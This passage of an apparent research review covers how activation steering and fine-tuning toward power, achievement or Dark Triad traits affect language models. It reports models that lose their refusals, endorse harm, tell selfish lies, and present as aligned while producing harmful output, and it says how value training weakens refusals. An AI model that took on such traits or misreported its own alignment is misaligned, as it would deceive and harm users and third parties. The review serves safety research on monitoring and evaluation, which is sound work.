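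| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 23.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 27.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 52.4% | 83.0% |

The paper labels this measure ASR@9, which probably means that a request counts as a success if any of nine attempts works. If so, the rates for single attempts would be lower. The increase is still very large. Steering in the same direction also made a model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more often, but it hardly helped with strict formatting instructions that the models already could not follow.

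This is harmful compliance as defined in this report, but it is not evidence about steering toward power, because the steering direction is an average over all ten values, including benevolence and universalism. The result shows that activation steering can break down refusals without pushing the model toward self-enhancement, so monitoring value scores might miss the danger entirely.

It also complicates any test of a prompted power direction. Such a direction probably contains some of the compliance effect, so it could raise harmful compliance even if power itself made no difference. A benevolence direction found in the same way would be a suitable control. In the game, the prompted direction led to more violations than the intrinsic one for both power and benevolence, which is consistent with this concern. But the differences are only two or three percentage points and could be due to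 chance.

### Steering between universalism and power in conversation

Steering may also wear off or become stronger as a conversation continues. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User* with three instruction-tuned models in ten-turn conversations. A second model played the user and could argue for the same value as the assistant or for the opposite one. In one scenario, the user asks whether to spend a limited budget on their own department or on a project that helps the whole organization.

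The steering direction is the average activation for texts about one value minus the average activation for texts about the opposing value. Steering toward power therefore also means steering away from universalism, so the experiment cannot show whether steering toward power alone would lower universalism.

To track the effect, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. They calculated the scores in a separate run without steering, so the added direction could not directly distort them. Their main measure is the universalism score minus the power score. A fall in this difference could mean the power score rose, the universalism score fell, or both.

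Without steering, the models leaned toward universalism, though only weakly in two of the three. When the simulated user argued for power, the assistant's balance shifted to power even without steering. Also steering the assistant toward power added little in Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but doing so with prompts had a further effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Across these conversations and a second set about self-direction and security, the user and assistant pulled in opposite directions in 48 cases, and the side that pushed for the models' original preference prevailed in 39 of them.

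The next table shows conversations in which both sides pushed for power. Drift is how much the balance changed from the first turn to the last, and a positive number means a return toward universalism. Another model rated how coherent the replies were, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Drift with prompt | Drift with activation steering | Coherence with prompt | Coherence with activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
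| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | −0.98 | 82.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 | −0.13 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | −0.44 | 92.7 | 91.7 |

The effect of the prompts faded, much as Kim and colleagues found for instructions about benevolence. The effect of activation steering held or grew stronger, but steering also damaged the replies, depending on the model and the value. Qwen's replies became repetitive. Llama stayed mostly fluent when steered toward power but broke down when steered toward universalism, with coherence as low as 23.1 in the smaller model.

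Stronger steering also did not reliably increase the shift toward power. In Qwen, raising the strength from 3 to 5 reduced the average shift from 0.75 to 0.36 and coherence from 61 to 26. A developer who measured only values might conclude from the smaller shift that the model was safer, even though its output had become mostly incoherent.

Liscio and colleagues did not measure harm. In their scenarios, wanting influence or an advantage for one's team is legitimate, so a reply that favors power is not necessarily harmful.

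### How well the probes detect power and achievement

A probe could serve as an indicator, because a developer can run it on every reply without giving the model a questionnaire. Liscio and colleagues used two measures to test theirs. The first is the chance that the probe scores a text that expresses a value higher than one that does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the labeled strength of the value. The table gives the range over the three models.

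| Value | Telling whether the value is present | Ranking how strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73–0.78 | 0.24–0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.82 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Benevolence | 0.78–0.81 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Universalism | 0.75–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |

The probes detected achievement well but could not rank texts by its strength, and they did only slightly better for power. This may be partly because the labeled texts had very similar achievement scores, which would leave little difference to rank. The probes' low average error for achievement suggests this. It was only 0.04 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, among the smallest for any value.

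If a developer steered a model toward self-enhancement, these probes would be poor at measuring the rise in power or achievement but better at detecting a fall in benevolence or universalism, which the human studies also suggest is the more useful warning sign. Even this use would need further testing, because the researchers trained the probes on separate short texts and did not compare their scores in conversations with human judgments.

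## Steering toward manipulative and callous traits

The text-game results do not show whether steering toward power increases moral violations by strengthening the pursuit of power or by weakening concern for others. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant because they steered models toward the Dark Triad, three personality traits that combine self-promotion and disregard for others in different proportions.

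In both experiments, the models chose harmful or exploitative actions more often in hypothetical situations. But harm was partly built into the steering material because it described manipulating and hurting people, which a wish for success need not involve.

### Ambition and lack of concern in people

The Dark Triad consists of narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynicism and strategic manipulation) and psychopathy (coldness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse). Psychologists treat all three as traits that vary in the general population, not as diagnoses.

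In *Relationship Between the Basic Human Values and the Dark Triad Traits*, Menzalin and Međedović gave 383 people in Serbia a 12-item test of the Dark Triad traits and a 21-item Schwartz values questionnaire. The table shows how the traits correlated with four of the values.

| Value | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
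| Benevolence | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Universalism | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.13 | −0.24 |

Narcissistic people valued power and achievement highly, but they rated benevolence about as highly as other people did. Of the three traits, psychopathy was linked least strongly to power and most strongly to low benevolence. In a regression that included all ten values, achievement predicted only narcissism, and low benevolence predicted only the other two traits.

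The paper doesn't mention centering the ratings. Centering would probably make narcissism's correlation with benevolence negative, because narcissistic people gave higher ratings to most of the other values. Narcissism may therefore lower the priority of other people's welfare relative to other values without lowering the rating people give it.

Other studies found a similar pattern. *Hedonism, achievement, and power* (Kajonius, Persson and Jonason) reports that, among 385 Swedes and Americans, the traits' correlations with values rise and fall in a wave around Schwartz's circle. *Values and the Dark Side* (Petrov, Lim, Fillon and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy all went with higher self-enhancement and lower self-transcendence. *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih,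 2026) reports that, in that analysis, narcissism had the strongest link to self-enhancement. The negative link to self-transcendence was twice as strong for Machiavellianism and psychopathy as for narcissism.

In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) gave 310 US adults questionnaires that split each trait into an ambitious part (seeking admiration, confidence, boldness) and an antagonistic part (rivalry, duplicity, meanness). The desire for status, meaning respect and admiration, was related to both parts, but more strongly to the ambitious one.

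Only the antagonistic parts were associated with unfriendly behavior. The standardized association with friendliness was −0.62 for meanness and −0.45 for rivalry, but slightly positive for boldness (0.11). These results are based on self-reports and do not establish causation. If models resemble people here, steering toward success should make a model more assertive without making it exploitative, and steering that reduces concern for others should be more harmful.

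### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on answers to personality questionnaires. Four came from OpenAI (the full and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), two from Google (the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5) and one from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct).

Each training example paired a statement with the answer, either strong agreement or strong disagreement, that indicated more of the trait. There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. The researchers left 20 of the psychopathy statements out of the GPT models' training because they violated OpenAI's usage policies. A "dark" composite combined all three sets. The researchers also trained four "light" versions with every answer reversed, which made eight versions of each model and 56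 in total.

They then gave every version four kinds of test, five times each:

- The Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire with no statements from the training data.
- An empathy questionnaire. One of its scales, affective dissonance, concerns pleasure at other people's suffering. In this study a lower score is worse.
- Twenty moral dilemmas. In half of them the harmful action is wrong by any standard, and in the other half it serves a greater good.
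- A game in which the model advises another player. In three rounds a lie benefits the model at the other player's expense, and in three others the truth helps the other player.

| Measure | Untrained | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
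| Affective dissonance (low is worse) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Recognizing emotions (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Endorses harm that is wrong by any standard | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Helpful truths (out of 3) | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

Lulla and colleagues report effect sizes as the share of total variation explained by the type of training. The share was 0.52 to 0.68 for the three traits, 0.45 for affective dissonance, 0.28 for empathic concern and 0.33 for recognizing emotions. It was 0.39 and 0.52 for the two kinds of dilemma, 0.32 for selfish lies and only 0.05 for helpful truths. These figures include the light models, so they overstate the difference between dark and untrained models. The effect was still large in a direct comparison,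 where Machiavellian training added about 1.6 standard deviations to endorsement of harm that is wrong by any standard.

### How far the training generalized

The rise on the Short Dark Triad shows that the models did more than memorize answers, but the generalization is modest because the questionnaire measures the same traits with similar statements. The light models averaged 1.89 on it, below the untrained models' score on any of its three scales. This suggests that the content of the training answers affected the scores, not just fine-tuning itself.

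The dilemmas and the game are less similar to the training data, but some of their results are close to chance. A model answering at random would endorse half of the harmful actions and tell 1.5 selfish lies. The Machiavellian and psychopathic models endorsed 54% and 50% of the actions that are wrong by any standard, and all three types of model told between 1.4 and 1.6 lies. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models follow instructions poorly, so some of the apparent dishonesty may be confusion.

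Confusion can't fully explain the results, because endorsement of harm for a greater good rose from 50%, the level expected by chance, to about 70%. The narcissistic models also had the same 27-point gap between the two kinds of dilemma as the untrained models, and random answers would have narrowed that gap.

Lulla and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to simulate personality profiles and let its behavior reflect the traits in its earlier answers. This prompt may account for part of the spread to new tasks. A test without it would show how much of the spread comes from training alone.

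They also stress that the training data contain no explicit instructions to deceive, endorse harm or reject empathy. This is literally true, but the answers in the data come close to such instructions. The Machiavellian set includes agreement with cheating when the risk of getting caught is low. The psychopathic set includes claims of past assault and theft, and denials of feeling guilty after hurting people.

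Of the three sets, the narcissistic one comes closest to testing ambition. Most of its statements concern leadership, attention and being special, and only about three of the 40 involve manipulating people or not wanting to do things for them. It still raised endorsement of harm, though less than the other two sets did, and it produced the most selfish lies.

However, narcissistic training also worsened affective dissonance, from 4.64 to 3.17. Concern for others fell as self-importance rose, so the experiment cannot show which change led to the lies. The models may also have learned narcissists' bad reputation from their training text, in which case a few typical narcissistic statements could bring in the rest of the stereotype.

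Lulla and colleagues say the lying mirrors their own study of 318 people, in which selfish lies predicted narcissism. That human result is weak, because their statistical model of narcissism predicted worse than guessing the average when they tested it on people it had not been fitted to. Their models of Machiavellianism and psychopathy did better on the same test, explaining 26% and 54% of the variation.

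### Steering Dark Triad features inside Llama

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct instead of its weights. Like sparse activation steering, their method works on features, obtained with a sparse autoencoder.

To find the features to steer, the researchers gave the model 140 statements from the same questionnaires. The model responded once as a manipulative person who exploits and deceives without remorse, and once as a kind and ethical person. They then picked the three features that best separated the two sets of responses. These features are labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and none of the labels refers to success or status.

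The researchers amplified all three features at once and ran each test five times. The table shows selected results, all on scales from 1 to 5. "Enjoying others' suffering" is affective dissonance with the scoring reversed, so a higher score is worse.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploitation:* reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| *Exploitation:* letting a useful misunderstanding continue | 2.00 | 3.60 |
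| *Grandiosity:* taking credit for a team's work | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| *Aggression:* retaliating after a public insult | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| *Deception:* letting a colleague take the blame | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Deception:* hiding a car's defect from a buyer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Empathy:* callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| *Empathy:* enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| *Empathy:* caring about others | 5.00 | 4.00 |
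| *Empathy:* recognizing emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 |

The first six rows come from a 12-item test of workplace and everyday situations that the researchers wrote. The average over all 12 items rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Berg and Lulla report this as an effect of 10.62 standard deviations, but that standard deviation measures only the variation between repeated runs of one model, which gave nearly identical answers. The rise of 0.77 points is a better measure of the effect's size.

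Each feature also had some effect by itself. Only "Acting without consequences" increased aggression or made the model more willing to ignore bullying, while "Manipulation and control" increased exploitation. Berg and Lulla write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but the separate rises they report (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32) add up to 0.85, which is more than the combined rise. Some behaviors, such as exploiting the misunderstanding, did appear only when all three features were active.

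The moral dilemmas are less informative because steering in either direction raised endorsement of harm. Steering toward the traits raised it from 20% to 48% in dilemmas where harm is wrong by any standard, and from 20% to 50% in those where harm serves a greater good. Steering away from them, which should have made the model kinder, raised it to 40% and 36%, respectively.

Reversing the steering lowered the model's ratings of its own Machiavellianism and psychopathy but, oddly, raised its rating of its own narcissism. This suggests that self-importance and callousness can change separately in a model, as they do in people, although it is one small result from five runs.

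### Whether deception really stayed the same

Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception depend on different processes in the model, perhaps because safety training specifically targets lying. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies.

Some of the evidence comes from the same kind of advice game that Lulla and colleagues used. The model's choices were identical in every condition, even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. They also stayed the same when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options. The model apparently recommended the second option whatever the consequences, so its choices are a poor measure of its willingness to lie.

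The two deception items in the table are better evidence. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12-item test averaged 4.83, which is only possible if those two items averaged at least 4. Their scores can therefore change, but steering the features did not change them. However, two items are a narrow basis for a claim about deception, and other results suggest that steering increased deception by silence. The steered model became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue for its own benefit. It also endorsed hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which it had rejected before.

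### Self-descriptions that don't match behavior

Berg and Lulla also steered three features that they found by searching for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". Steering these features raised the model's score on the Short Dark Triad, a trait questionnaire, from 2.56 to 2.96, but its score on the 12-item situation test barely changed (1.38 to 1.33). A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have expected worse conduct than the situation test showed.

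*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found the opposite mismatch when it examined emergent misalignment in copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct trained on six different datasets. Some of these models often produced harmful output while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. Self-reported callousness is therefore weak evidence of harm unless a test of conduct supports it, and even the situation test measures only what the model says it would do.

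### Comparison with power and achievement steering

Dark Triad steering differs from value steering because its material includes cheating and indifference to suffering. Achievement and dominance, as Abootorabi and colleagues define them, require neither. Berg and Lulla's method also contrasts an exploitative person with a kind one, so the resulting features may reflect the loss of kindness as much as any gain in ambition.

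Six of the 36 statements in the Machiavellian training set concern wealth, status, giving orders or control, which is close to Schwartz's definition of power. Many of the others are about lying, cheating or distrusting people, so the increase in harmful choices could come from either group.

Earlier results suggest that the effects of steering toward power fall between those of steering toward achievement and toward the Dark Triad. The power prompt lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score far more than the achievement prompt did, and in the persona search by Shen and colleagues, power personas led to harmful text more often than achievement personas (72% against 42%). This ordering fits the view that exploitation depends more on losing concern for others than on ambition, but the results come from different models and definitions of harm, so their effect sizes cannot be compared.

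The Dark Triad experiments show that a small intervention can make a model both more callous and more willing to choose harmful actions. Because the steering material promoted both, the experiments do not establish that the callousness caused the choices. Neither experiment tested the steered models with a Schwartz questionnaire or measured their compliance with harmful requests, so it is unknown whether their benevolence scores fell or whether they would have helped a user exploit someone.

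A more direct test would divide the Machiavellian statements into three groups and train a separate copy of a model on each. The first group would cover only wealth, status and control, the second only cheating and lying, and the third would reject concern for others without mentioning any gain. If the copy trained on the first group kept its benevolence score and refused harmful requests as often as before, ambition alone would be unlikely to have caused the harm.

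## Comparison cases: suppressing power and training other values

If pushing a model toward power reduces its concern for others, pushing it away from power should increase that concern. If power itself makes a model less safe, training toward an unrelated value should not change how often the model refuses harmful requests. One 2026 study lowered power in four models, but its published results do not show whether benevolence rose. Another 2026 study trained eight models on everyday values, and refusals fell most after training on creativity, which does not conflict with caring about people.

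### Measuring spillover per unit of change

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) built 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The 56 values are grouped under Schwartz's ten broad values. Power, for example, covers social power, authority, wealth, public image and social recognition.

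The tested model rates each action from 1 to 5. Chen and Shen convert the rating to a score between −1 and 1, and reverse the sign when the action goes against the value. A high rating for an action that rejects authority therefore lowers the power score. The gain on a value is its average score after steering minus its average score before.

To compare spillover between strong and weak steering, they define the gain-normalized deviation:

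gain-normalized deviation = average shift in another value ÷ absolute gain on the target value

In an invented example, a prompt lowers a model's power score from 0.10 to −0.10, and its benevolence score rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The gain on power is −0.20 and the shift in benevolence is +0.05. Dividing the shift by the absolute size of the gain gives benevolence a gain-normalized deviation of 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. If a weaker prompt lowered power by 0.10 but raised benevolence by the same 0.05, the deviation would be 0.50, or twice as much spillover per unit of change in power.

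The sign shows the direction of the spillover. When a developer suppresses power, the circle predicts positive numbers for benevolence and universalism. But the measure is unreliable when steering barely changes the target value. If power moved by only 0.01, the same rise in benevolence would give a deviation of 5.

This is the right measure for testing whether the effect reverses, but the paper gives no table of it. The main results are gains and a coupling score, which cannot show whether the effect reverses.

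### Why the coupling score does not show direction

The coupling score measures how strongly the shifts in different values move together. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation between their shifts across the test samples. They then combine the correlations:

coupling score = √(sum of squared correlations) ÷ √(number of values)

The next table shows what this leaves out. In these invented cases, steering changes power by −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 in four scenes.

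| Invented case | Shifts in benevolence | Average shift | Correlation with power | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.4 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C | +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |

Benevolence rises in every scene in case A and falls in every scene in case B, but the correlation is the same because it depends only on the order of the shifts. Squaring the correlation then removes the difference between A and C, so all three cases add the same amount to the score. Chen and Shen also draw diagrams that keep the sign of each correlation, but the sign does not distinguish A from B.

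The coupling was also weak, with scores from 0.09 to 0.15 across the prompting experiments. If the researchers applied the formula as printed and left out each value's correlation with itself, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04. Comparing two runs of an unsteered model would show how much of the score comes from random variation in the answers.

Chen and Shen argue that coupling between values follows the circle, because the highest-scoring values tend to be neighbors. Conformity, tradition and security often ranked near the top. But high scores for three neighboring values are not evidence that power and benevolence trade off. The strongest links between pairs were also often between values far apart on the circle.

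### How far power fell

The steering prompt defined a value and gave two, four or eight examples of decisions for or against it. The main experiments suppressed power, hedonism and stimulation and promoted security. Additional runs in an appendix steered toward benevolence and universalism. The table shows the gain on the target value for each number of examples.

| Model | Suppressing power | Promoting benevolence | Promoting universalism |
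|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.03, −0.04, 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.12, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.13, 0.17, 0.13 | −0.09, 0.18, 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.22, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.07, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.18, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.24 |
| *Coupling score, all models* | 0.09–0.14 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.10–0.15 |

A positive number in the power column presumably means that power fell, because Chen and Shen treat negative gains as failures. Under the printed formula, however, successful suppression would give a negative gain.

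On that reading, the prompts lowered power in all four models, by at most 0.26 on a scale two points wide. They lowered hedonism more than power in every model except GPT-4o-mini, by as much as 0.83 in Gemini. The models may have already rated power low, which would leave less room for it to fall.

In the appendix runs, prompts could raise benevolence in all four models, but their effect on universalism was erratic in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. The runs do not show whether power fell as benevolence rose. The coupling scores were about the same for all three targets.

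Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The average gain for power over six stages of training was 0.09 with DPO and about −0.01 with supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning achieved higher gains for stimulation (0.25 against 0.08) but not for power, although the paper says that its gains were higher. Both methods also failed on security, where training meant to strengthen the value weakened it by 0.12 to 0.15. Researchers therefore need to check that the target value changed before they interpret any spillover. If benevolence had stayed constant after supervised fine-tuning against power, this would not be evidence for or against the circle, since power hardly changed.

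### Less power, less help

Chen and Shen connect coupling to "risk amplification", their term for a model's ratings becoming more extreme after steering, for instance by moving from mild to strong agreement. The term does not refer to harmful acts. Values with high coupling showed more amplification, but Chen and Shen did not ask the models to help with anything dangerous, and human raters scored the actions 4.3 out of 5 for harmlessness.

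One of the paper's examples, set at a free health fair in a crowded community center, does bear on concern for others. Before steering, the model guides families to the services and offers to watch their children. After a prompt that suppresses power, it avoids directing anyone and waits quietly while the families manage on their own.

Suppressing power made the model less helpful in this example, the opposite of what the circle predicts. This is probably because organizing people is a mild use of authority, so a model that avoids authority also stops organizing. Chen and Shen picked the example because the change was large, so it does not show how common this effect is.

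Two more examples concern values that the study classes as achievement: being capable and self-respect. When steered toward being capable, the model went from translating for people on request to reorganizing the whole fair and assigning roles. It became more controlling but no less concerned with the fair's success. When steered away from self-respect, it stopped objecting to staff who treated a family dismissively, which left the family without someone to speak up for it.

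The evidence that lowering power improves behavior still comes mainly from Nie and colleagues' text games, where the profile that lowered power also raised concern for others. The health fair case suggests that lowering power alone could have a different effect.

### Training on fifteen everyday values

The second study tests whether training on values unrelated to power changes refusals. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 values that a chatbot might express, such as empathy, humor and privacy. None of the 15 corresponds to power or achievement.

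They took their examples from four public collections of preference data. Each item has a user's request, a response that a person or model preferred, and a response that it rejected. The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the values that each response expresses.
2. For a target value, the researchers keep only the pairs in which exactly one response expresses it.
3. If the rejected response is the one that expresses the value, they swap the two, so that the preferred response always expresses it.
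4. They train a copy of the model on these pairs with DPO.

The eight starting models come from three families: OLMo-2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Three are base models, and the other five were further trained as assistants.

The researchers tested harmful compliance with AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, threats and discrimination. For these tests, they also used a system prompt to instruct each trained model to express its target value. They then used another model to judge whether each reply reasonably attempted to carry out the instruction.

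The table shows whether refusals rose or fell, along with details of the training data. The fourth column shows how often the trained and prompted models expressed the target value when writing about political issues.

| Target value | Training pairs | Share swapped | Expressed in | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 53% | 71% of texts | Rose |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 55% | 25% | Rose |
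| Legality | 8,543 | 48% | 20% | Rose |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 51% | 15% | Rose |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 49% | 22% | Fell most |
| Deception | 1,780 | 62% | 9% | Fell |
| Violence | 637 | 64% | 3% | Fell |

Arora and colleagues show the size of the changes in refusals only in a chart, averaged over all eight models. Readers therefore can't tell whether refusals fell more in models with safety training than in base models.

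Most of the results are unsurprising. A model trained to prefer deceptive or violent answers should refuse less, and one trained to care about the law should refuse more. The exception is creativity, which Chen and Shen list under self-direction. Self-direction is next to universalism on the circle and far from power, so the circle gives no particular reason to expect creativity to threaten safety.

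The creativity-trained models still expressed care. The five values that those with assistant training expressed most often were creativity, innovation, inclusivity, empathy and understanding. This result comes from essays and other writing about political issues, so it does not show which values the models expressed in response to harmful requests. It suggests, however, that a model can refuse less often while still sounding considerate.

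*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* warns about positive and neutral values. In these tests, the warning holds for creativity, which the researchers class as neutral, but not for positive values such as empathy and honesty.

### Why creativity might weaken refusals

General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed after value training. The amount of training cannot explain the direction of the effect either, because the honesty set was slightly larger than the creativity set, yet training on honesty raised refusals. The amount may explain why creativity had a larger effect than violence, which had about a fiftieth as many training pairs.

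The content of the pairs explains this better. Two of the four collections were designed partly to teach harmlessness, so some of their requests are harmful. For example, a user might ask for a scam email, and one response refuses while the other writes an inventive scam. Only the scam is creative, so the pair enters the creativity set with the scam as the preferred answer. If the refusal was the preferred answer in the original data, the swap trains the model to write the scam instead of refusing.

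The researchers also swapped about half of the pairs in the honesty and empathy sets. But a refusal can be honest or sympathetic, so those sets probably favored refusals more often than the creativity set did. Retraining on the creativity set without its harmful requests would test this explanation.

Training might also weaken refusals in other ways. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training models to answer harmless questions they used to refuse also makes them willing to comply with harmful requests. Creative work may also involve role-play. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on 95 roles raised its average role-play score from 19.6 to 27.3 but made it somewhat less safe.

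The system prompt is another possible cause. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2, the target value appeared in 2.7% of texts without steering, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both, so training added little to the prompt's effect. An instruction to be creative could therefore have caused much of the fall in refusals in instruction-tuned models. Testing the trained models without the prompt would show how much of the fall remains.

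### Empathy does not always make a model safer

Whether empathy training increases refusals also depends on the method. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models less resistant to deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

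Training a model to be warm or empathetic has raised refusals in one study, left them unchanged in another and weakened safety in a third. The studies differ in their training data, their tests and the trait they trained. A warm tone is not the same as concern for people's welfare, and a tendency to please users may make a model more likely to give in when they insist. Human annotators found empathy in only 38% of the examples they checked from the empathy training set, perhaps because most chatbot replies sound empathetic anyway. That set may also have taught the models something other than empathy.

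These results also matter for training models toward benevolence. Such training might change only a model's tone, so if refusals did not rise, that would not show that benevolence is irrelevant to safety.

### Choosing a comparison for power

Given the creativity result, any study of power needs a comparison model trained in the same way as the power model but toward a different value.

For two of their models, Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained a second version with the same settings. The warm versions made more factual errors than the original models, while the cold ones ranged from 3 percentage points more errors to 13 points fewer. Because only the style differed, the researchers could attribute the warm versions' extra errors to warmth instead of to fine-tuning itself.

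Researchers studying power could likewise rewrite one set of harmless replies twice, once to express power and once to express creativity. Suppose, hypothetically, that refusals fell by 20 percentage points with the power version and by 18 with the creativity version. Only two points of the drop would be specific to power. Without the comparison, all 20 would look like an effect of self-enhancement.

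A model trained on benevolence would be useful as a second comparison, but misleading as the only one. If power training lowered refusals by 20 points and benevolence training raised them by 10, the power model would look 30 points worse, although a third of that gap would come from the benevolence model's improvement. A value that favors neither control over people nor care for them gives a better baseline.

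Using the same number of examples does not ensure that the two interventions are equally strong. In the study by Arora and colleagues, justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about 50% of the trained models' texts, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in 14%. Researchers would need to measure how much each target value changed and compare models with similar changes.

They would also need to separate changes in values from changes in refusals. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a LessWrong post about predicting value changes from training data, found that value scores were correlated with a model's general tendency to refuse, and introduced a modified test to remove the correlation. Without that correction, a power-trained model could appear less benevolent than before only because it had become more willing to answer.

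## Whether value measurements can predict harmful behavior

Value measurements provide some information about a model's safety, but developers cannot yet rely on them to warn of harm from steering a model toward power. Before training, the best forecasts identify some, but fewer than half, of the values that will change most. After training, developers can often use value scores to identify the safer of two models. But researchers have mostly compared different models, so it is unclear whether a change in one model's scores means that model has become more harmful.

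### What a useful warning requires

A useful warning meets four conditions:

1. It comes before anyone finds the harm, and ideally before the training that causes it.
2. It misses few of the models that become more harmful.
3. It raises few false alarms.
4. It adds something to testing the model on harmful requests.

When harm is rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if it catches most of the harmful models. Suppose a company fine-tunes 200 copies of a model and 20 become more harmful. An alarm based on a drop in measured benevolence flags 16 of those 20, but it also flags 36 of the other 180, so 36 of its 52 warnings are false.

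Value scores may also add little to a direct test of harmful behavior. A developer can send a finished model several hundred harmful requests and count how many it carries out. The model's value scores are useful only if they predict harm that those requests do not cover, or if they take much less work to collect.

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, value scores were linked to refusal, so they may partly duplicate a count of refusals. Claude models ranked values higher when expressing them often meant refusing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked those values lower. In the modified test, changes in values during training still tracked refusal, though less closely.

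### Forecasting how training on one value changes others

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at a forecast. It uses 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and being considerate toward third parties. None of the 66 is a desire for power or achievement, so the experiment does not test Schwartz's circle directly. It also leaves out the most dangerous kinds of harm, because the researchers dropped values whose opposite a normal model would refuse to write, such as not helping with biological weapons.

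The researchers trained copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They trained one set of copies with DPO on 4,000 preference pairs per value, and another with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example answers per value.

They then gave every copy scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. There were 11,188 scenarios in total. Another model judged how well each reply followed a given value, and the average over scenarios gave an adherence score from 0 to 1. If *a* is the score before training and *a*′ the score after it, the effect of training on value 1 on value 2 is:

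G(value 1, value 2) = (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) if the score rose or stayed the same

G(value 1, value 2) = (*a*′ − *a*) ÷ *a* if the score fell

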